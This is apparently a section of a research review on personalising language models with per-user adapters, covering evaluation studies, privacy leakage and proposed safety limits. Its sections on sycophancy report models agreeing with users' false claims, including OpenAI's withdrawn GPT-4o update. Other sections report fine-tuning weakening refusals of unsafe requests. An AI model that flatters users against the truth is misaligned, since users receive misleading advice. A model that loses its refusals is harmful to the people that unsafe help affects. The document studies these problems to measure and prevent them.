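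Errors about individuals partly cancelled out, so the simulated participants' scores for the four models had a correlation of 0.99 with the real participants' scores. But the simulated participants ranked the model fine-tuned on pooled data above the personally fine-tuned one, and the real participants ranked them the other way round. A study of personalisation depends on that comparison, so a high overall correlation isn't enough. The order of the answers also affected the simulations. When GPT-4o held the conversations itself, it ranked the first model in its list best 44.9% of the time and the last one 7.2%. Judging each pair in both orders, as Hong and colleagues did, reduces this problem.

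A model judge is more useful when it has the person's own text for comparison. In *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the real continuation of an author's story with two imitations, one from a LoRA trained on the author's work and one from a prompt with three retrieved passages. The LoRA won 59.8% of comparisons. Its lead was larger on vocabulary (64.6%) than on meaning (55.2%), which suggests that the adapter learned the author's voice more than their subjects. The published 95% interval for the overall win rate, 56.5% to 63.1%, is probably too narrow because the 750 judgements cover only 250 continuations, each judged three times.

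Even if human raters agree with a model judge, that may not show that a personalised model works for real users. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) compared its method with persona prompting and used three volunteers to check the model judge. Their majority verdict matched the judge's on about three-quarters of items. It favoured the new method on 90 items and persona prompting on 66, with 40 ties. If the methods were equally good, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in 15. The volunteers also judged how well answers fitted a stated preference that wasn't their own.

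### Asking the people whose data trained the model

Few studies run blind tests in which people judge the output of models fine-tuned on their own data. Kirk and colleagues' experiment with 530 former PRISM participants is by far the strongest. Each person talked to four models at once, in four conversations on different subjects. The personal model used Li, Lipton and Leqi's method, with fine-tuned shared weights and ten learned vectors for each person. The pooled model was trained on everyone's ratings with ordinary DPO. Both started from Llama 3.1 8B, which was also tested without further tuning. The profile-prompted model was an 8- or 70-billion-parameter Llama model given the person's demographics, either alone or with a summary of their preferences.

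| Model | Favourite after one answer | Average rating after the conversation, relative to the untuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Personal fine-tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 points |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 points |
| Untuned model | 22.0% | – |
| Profile prompting | 17.7% | −3.6 points |

People rated the personal model only about 1.5 points higher than the pooled one on a 100-point scale, so most of the benefit came from fine-tuning on PRISM rather than from personalisation. Among people whose favourite was one of the two fine-tuned models, 52.7% chose the personal one. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference in ratings was statistically significant, but the difference in first choices narrowly missed the usual threshold.

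The experiment also covers two of the harder kinds of generalisation, over time and to a new subject. The training ratings were from 2023 and the test took place in September 2025, so the advantage of fine-tuning had lasted for two years. People's wishes had been fairly stable, with 92% saying that their original description of how an AI should behave still held. The advantage was no smaller for conversations about emotional wellbeing, which the training conversations hadn't set out to cover.

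Answer length explains part of the result. First answers averaged 355 characters for the fine-tuned models, 306 for the untuned model and 262 for profile prompting, and each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. After adjustment for length, the personal model still beat the untuned one. The pooled model's advantage shrank more, and profile prompting was no longer significantly worse in people's choices and rankings. Kirk and colleagues also warn that they did not optimise their prompts and that prompting probably works better with the most capable models. Their result therefore doesn't show that adapters would beat a good prompt used with one of those models.

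In *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) ran a much smaller study, in which 16 people edited emails drafted by GPT-4. Their method, DITTO, fine-tunes a model on fewer than ten such emails. It treats the person's text as better than anything the model writes, including answers from earlier in training, so a few emails yield many preference pairs for DPO. DITTO's win rate exceeded that of supervised fine-tuning on the same emails by 12 points, that of a prompt containing the emails by about 24 points, and that of prompts the participants wrote themselves by about 28 points.

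These gains are much larger than those in Kirk and colleagues' experiment, which makes sense because an edited email shows how someone writes and the test was to write more emails, whereas PRISM's participants had rated short answers on many subjects. But the comparisons didn't include a model trained on other participants' emails. If most of the 16 participants disliked the same habits in GPT-4's drafts, one shared model could have achieved much of the gain.

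Kirk and colleagues didn't give anyone a model with another participant's vectors. Such a model would be the most useful addition to a future experiment, and participants should compare it directly with their own instead of choosing among four versions. If people truly preferred their own version 52.7% of the time, a study would need about 2,700 such comparisons, or about five from each of 530 people, for an 80% chance of detecting the preference.

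## Checking for losses in safety, accuracy and independence

People can prefer a fitted model's answers and still get worse advice from it. In Kirk and colleagues' blind test, for example, people might have voted for a model that had learned to agree with their mistakes. Fitting can do harm in three main ways. The update can overwrite general training, including the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Training on the person's approval can reward agreement over truth. The model can also stop offering options the person might have wanted. None of these harms necessarily lowers accuracy on the person's held-out choices, so developers need separate tests, run on the same prompts before and after personalisation.

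### Lost refusals after harmless training

An adapter can weaken a model's refusals even if its training data contain nothing harmful. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained LoRAs for two small models on about 14,600 ordinary questions and answers, then gave the models 440 unsafe requests. The share of requests fulfilled rose substantially with both models and both training datasets. Changing only the random seed used in training also affected this share, which ranged from 73% to 82% for a one-billion-parameter Llama model after four passes over one dataset.

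The same model lost much less when Fraser and colleagues trained it on its own answers to the same questions. Unfamiliar text therefore seems to cause most of the loss. This is a concern for personal adapters, which are meant to teach a model to write text it otherwise wouldn't. But few people could supply 14,600 examples, and a few dozen would probably change the model much less.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) later found less consistent effects in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They trained LoRAs on tasks with checkable answers and tested the models on 1,840 unsafe questions. They also tried SafeLoRA, which compares a model's weights before and after its general alignment training and treats the difference as the part of weight space that matters for safety. If a LoRA update is too far from that part, SafeLoRA projects the update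 back onto it. The table shows four of the 16 combinations, using the most accurate version of each method.

| Model and task | Harmful answers before | Harmful, LoRA | Harmful, SafeLoRA | Task accuracy, LoRA | Task accuracy, SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, school maths | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.2% | 68.5% | 67.8% |
| Llama 8B, science with reasoning | 5.1% | 3.6% | 6.7% | 74.1% | 69.9% |
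| Qwen 4B, school maths | 27.0% | 8.5% | 6.9% | 72.8% | 79.1% |
| Qwen 4B, multiple-choice science | 27.0% | 48.7% | 5.8% | 86.9% | 85.9% |

The 48.7% is largely a judging error. Training on one-letter answers led the model to answer safety questions with a single letter too, and the automatic judge marked many of those letters as harmful. SafeLoRA often helped, but with Llama on the science task it produced more harmful answers and lower accuracy than ordinary LoRA.

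Other methods protect refusals during training with a penalty that keeps the model close to a reference copy, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) strengthens the penalty when a separate "safety critic" predicts harm. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) restricts only the probabilities of safety-related tokens, which should leave an adapter freer to learn a person's tone. Both papers tested their methods on training data that included harmful examples, which most personal histories wouldn't contain.

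Fitting can also damage ordinary abilities, as Dong and colleagues found for reasoning in reward models. *From Retrieval to Weights* trained adapters for 150 people on web pages from their search histories. On a small control set, the adapters gave the highest probability to the text of the correct answer at least 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the base model. They had gained knowledge but couldn't follow a simple answer format, doing no better than chance when they had to answer with a letter from A to D.

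A developer can check for such losses by running unsafe requests, factual questions and formatting instructions with the adapter off and then on. The set should include harmless requests that sound dangerous, or a model that refuses everything will pass. Someone should also read a sample of the answers, given how badly the automatic judge handled single letters. An operator with a million adapters can't test them all this way, but can test a random sample. If 1% of the adapters are unsafe, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one unsafe adapter.

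### When approval rewards agreement

Sycophancy is agreeing with a person when the situation calls for correction or doubt. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o with an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company withdrew the update and said in an early assessment that this reward, together with other changes, may have made the model sycophantic. *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, a commentary, summarises the diagnosis that the new feedback weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

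That update used everyone's feedback, and a personal adapter could learn the same tendency more strongly. Suppose a base model wrongly agrees with a mistaken claim 20% of the time and corrects it otherwise. If people overall prefer the agreeing answer 52% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model assigns it a reward 0.08 higher than the correction. If one person prefers it 70% of the time, the difference is 0.85. Under the exact solution that DPO relies on, with $\beta = 0.5$, the model would wrongly agree 23% of the time after training on the pooled preferences and 58% after training on that person's.

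In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how often people's choices reward agreement by grading answers in three datasets on how far they validated the user's claim. They subtracted how often people preferred the less validating answer from how often they preferred the more validating one. The gap was 10.6 points in HH-RLHF (a set of crowdworkers' choices), 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment. In many of these cases the user was right and agreement was appropriate. But when the user made an invalid moral claim, choices in Chatbot Arena favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 points, while those in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less validating one.

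These averages weaken the idea that human preferences inevitably teach flattery, but one person's data may still teach it. The preference for validation was stronger in conversations where the user seemed less open to disagreement. Pooled training dilutes such choices with other people's data, but an adapter for one of those users would learn almost entirely from that user's choices. A developer can check for this before training by calculating the same gap on only those of the person's pairs in which their claim was wrong.

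Bhattacharjee and colleagues also showed that fine-tuning a model's weights can increase inappropriate agreement even when the reward is meant to encourage something else. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with an AI judge whose instructions emphasised either values such as supportiveness and social harmony or their opposites. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the values emphasised, 36.9% with the opposite emphasis and 37.9% with a neutral judge. Emphasising the value produced more inappropriate agreement than the opposite emphasis for all 20 values, but the team had selected those values because they seemed likely to reward agreement, and randomly chosen values had mixed effects. A personal reward model that learned a user's preference for supportive answers might also increase inappropriate agreement.

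The same paper's largest effect came from profile prompting, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The team wrote 3,298 messages for synthetic personas and labelled the validity of the claim in each. Putting the matching persona's profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points across 14 models. The increase was 6.9 points for medium-stakes claims and 7.0 for high-stakes ones. Every model got worse, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A different persona's profile had little effect.

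The effect of the profile shrank when about 32,000 tokens of conversation separated it from the message. An adapter's effect might not shrink this way, because its weights act on every token, but it also depends on the data the adapter was trained on. In *From Retrieval to Weights*, people's adapters made their own wrong answers to knowledge questions less likely. Those adapters were trained on pages people had visited, so this result is reassuring only about that kind of data, not about training on answers people had approved of.

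A useful check for sycophancy pairs a true claim with a false one on subjects the person has firm views about. The developer compares the model's responses with the adapter off, with it on, and with another person's adapter. The score should count both the true claims the model disputes and the false claims it fails to correct, since a model that contradicts everything is no improvement.

### Irrelevant details and missing options

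Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models with a user profile, memories of earlier conversations, both, or neither in the prompt. The profile covered ten attributes, including age, profession, health and preferences. Averaging the published scores for the 13 models gives these results, on scales where 100 is best:

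| Measure | Neither | Profile | Memories | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping irrelevant personal details out | 100 | 51 | 95 | 54 |
| Including options useful to the person | 81 | 43 | 55 | 40 |
| Resisting sycophancy | 87 | 31 | 67 | 25 |

The first measure used questions whose answers don't depend on who is asking. Models sometimes turned a factual reply into personal advice, or mentioned the user's job or mood when these weren't relevant. A model with no profile can hardly make that mistake, so its score of 100 is expected. Adding a profile also lowered accuracy on standard maths and knowledge questions by as much as 4.3%. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) similarly reports factual errors after adding a user's history, and proposes a correction applied while the model is writing.

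To measure what personalised answers leave out, Wang, Wu and colleagues combined 50 personas with 100 requests for advice. They collected the options that models offered to any persona, about 20 per request, and marked which would be useful to each persona. They then generated 20 personalised answers for each persona and request. The models left out different useful options depending on the persona's gender, age and physical health, and the researchers concluded that personalisation amplified stereotypes.

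Some of this narrowing may be welcome, since a good adviser doesn't list everything. The sycophancy score also counts shifts from a general answer towards the user's preferences, which users sometimes want. Still, when the team reversed the preference in a profile, 94.8% of the answers reversed too.

Asking the model to consider first whether it needed the personal information helped with irrelevant details, where Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 16 to 91 with both profile and memories in the prompt. It helped less with useful options, where GPT-5.4-mini's score rose only from 39 to 45, compared with 87 without personal data. The instruction may not help even this much with an adapter, because a prompt can't stop a model from using its own weights.

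*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that harmless stored memories made agents more likely to comply with harmful requests in most categories. The effect was smallest in a system that stored abstract memories instead of detailed episodes, which suggests storing less detail where the task allows it.

To test whether an adapter narrows a model's answers, a developer can ask open questions about, say, careers or holidays, sample 20 answers with the adapter off and 20 with it on, and list the options that disappear. The user can then say which of the missing options they would have wanted to see. A single answer shows little about the range of options, and even a sample of 20 has a 12% chance of missing an option that appears in a tenth of answers.

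### What an adapter can reveal

A small adapter file can hold a lot of information about its training data. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained LoRAs on random tokens, which a model can predict only by memorising them. The adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trained weight. At 2 bits per weight, the 4.19-million-weight adapter from One PEFT Per User could hold about a megabyte, or about 170,000 words of plain text. Ordinary training wouldn't fill that capacity, though, because the experiment trained its adapters for up to 256,000 steps to make them memorise as much as possible.

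What an adapter stores depends on the training method. Tan, Du and Feng planted secret numbers in the training answers for a task. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets and 60% of the information in eight-digit ones. Reinforcement learning stored none, because it learns only from answers the model produces, and the model rarely or never produced the secrets. DPO trains on the words of the person's preferred answers, so its risk is probably closer to that of supervised fine-tuning.

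An outsider might try to recover an adapter's training text, or only to tell whether it included a particular text. Recovery seems difficult, since *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found LoRA fine-tuning highly resistant to it. Telling whether a text was included is easier. Researchers measure this as the chance that a test ranks a training example above one the model hasn't seen, so guessing would score 0.5. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) reports 0.775 under cautious training settings, and found that the risk increases when the original model is available for comparison. It often is, because anyone can download an open base model. *From Retrieval to Weights* also found that each adapter improved predictions of its owner's unseen text more than predictions of other people's. An adapter may therefore help to identify its owner from texts that weren't used to train it.

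Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single training example by adding noise during training. Including or removing one example can then change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a small allowance for failure. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested this with a one-billion-parameter model in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*. For a LoRA trained on company emails, recognition of training examples was perfect without the noise, 0.73 with $\varepsilon = 8$ and 0.52 with $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

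This guarantee covers each email separately, so a hundred emails together can still reveal more about the person who wrote them. Extending it to a person's entire history would make their adapter almost the same as anyone else's, which would defeat its purpose. The noise is better suited to parts that many people share. *SDFLoRA* (2026) adds noise to a shared LoRA module but not to each person's private module.

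Training on the person's own device keeps the raw history away from the provider, but the finished adapter is still sensitive if the person uploads it, backs it up or shares it. In federated training, many devices train on their own data and send only updates to a server, which combines them into a shared model. These updates can still expose private information, according to *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026), and adding noise to them often reduces performance.

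Federated methods for personal reward models may also collect a summary of each person. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) keeps people's choices on their devices, but the server receives a vector describing each person's preferences and groups similar people together. This vector is still a profile of the person, though it reveals less than the choices would.

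### How far to follow one person

The case for individual preferences starts from the fact that pooling favours the majority. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, adds that people in the minority on several traits, such as formality and level of detail, lose out on each. Gârbacea answers the objection that most users seem satisfied by pointing out that they have never had a better-fitting model to compare with. Even OpenAI wrote, when explaining its failed update in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that "a single default can't capture every preference".

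So far, the measured benefit for real people is small. On average, Kirk and colleagues' participants only slightly preferred the personal model to the pooled one, although people with unusual tastes could have benefited more.

If a million people each use a different model, regulators can't easily audit them, and nobody knows what behaviour to expect. Kirk and other researchers have therefore argued for personalisation within shared limits. Gârbacea accepts such limits, so the disagreement is mostly about where they should lie. Her proposal lets people choose tone, length, format and technical level, requires safeguards for value-laden or emotional subjects, and keeps the standards for factual accuracy, safety-critical information and harm to others the same for everyone. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) similarly calls for stronger consent and data-deletion rights when a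 system infers someone's health, politics or emotional state.

These categories overlap in practice. Someone who prefers short answers may get one about a medicine that leaves out a dangerous interaction. The preference is legitimate and every sentence in the answer could be true, but the answer is unsafe. A limit therefore has to cover omissions as well as false statements.

A fitted model may also reinforce what people already think. If it mostly presents arguments they like, they will have fewer occasions to change their minds, and the next version will be trained on choices that reflect the same views. Gârbacea takes this risk seriously but replies that shared models also reduce diversity. She cites a study in which prolonged use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. She adds that many people don't want to be confined to their own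 opinions, and that a model can learn this preference too.

That last reply works only if developers ask users what they want. Someone may want to hear opposing arguments and still pick the agreeable answer each time, and a reward model trained on those choices would not reflect that wish. On contested subjects, it seems reasonable to give more weight to what people say they want than to what they click. But some users will say they want no opposing views, and critics can fairly argue that a shared limit must then override the stated preference. Gârbacea would keep a minimum of diversity in that case, so someone other than the user must decide how much.

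### Fixed limits around a personal adapter

In the simplest arrangement, the system generates several answers, a shared checker removes any that are unsafe or misleading, and the personal reward model chooses among the rest. Suppose the reward model would score three answers about a medicine 5, 3 and 2, but the checker rejects the first because it omits a drug interaction. The system then returns the second. Adding a safety score to the personal score would be riskier, because a strong enough preference could outweigh a low safety score.

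Developers can also build the limit into training. They choose a fixed set of prompts $S$, with unsafe requests, factual questions and mistaken claims, and penalise the adapter for changing the base model's answers to them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{person}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in S}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{adapter}}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

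The adapter can still change the model's tone elsewhere. The penalty only preserves what the base model already does, including its mistakes, and may not work for prompts unlike those in $S$.

A third option is to switch the adapter off for some questions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving profiles out when a task calls for factual correction, and the same rule could apply to adapters. This requires an unmerged adapter and a reliable way of recognising such questions. The person also loses their preferred style on serious subjects. To preserve it, the adapter could rewrite the base model's answer, as the adapter in *Small Is Enough* did with AI-edited text. The checker would then have to examine the rewritten version, because the adapter can drop a warning when it shortens a paragraph.

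An adapter that keeps learning needs the same tests after every update. The operator should save the last version that passed, so the person can go back to it if a later one fails.
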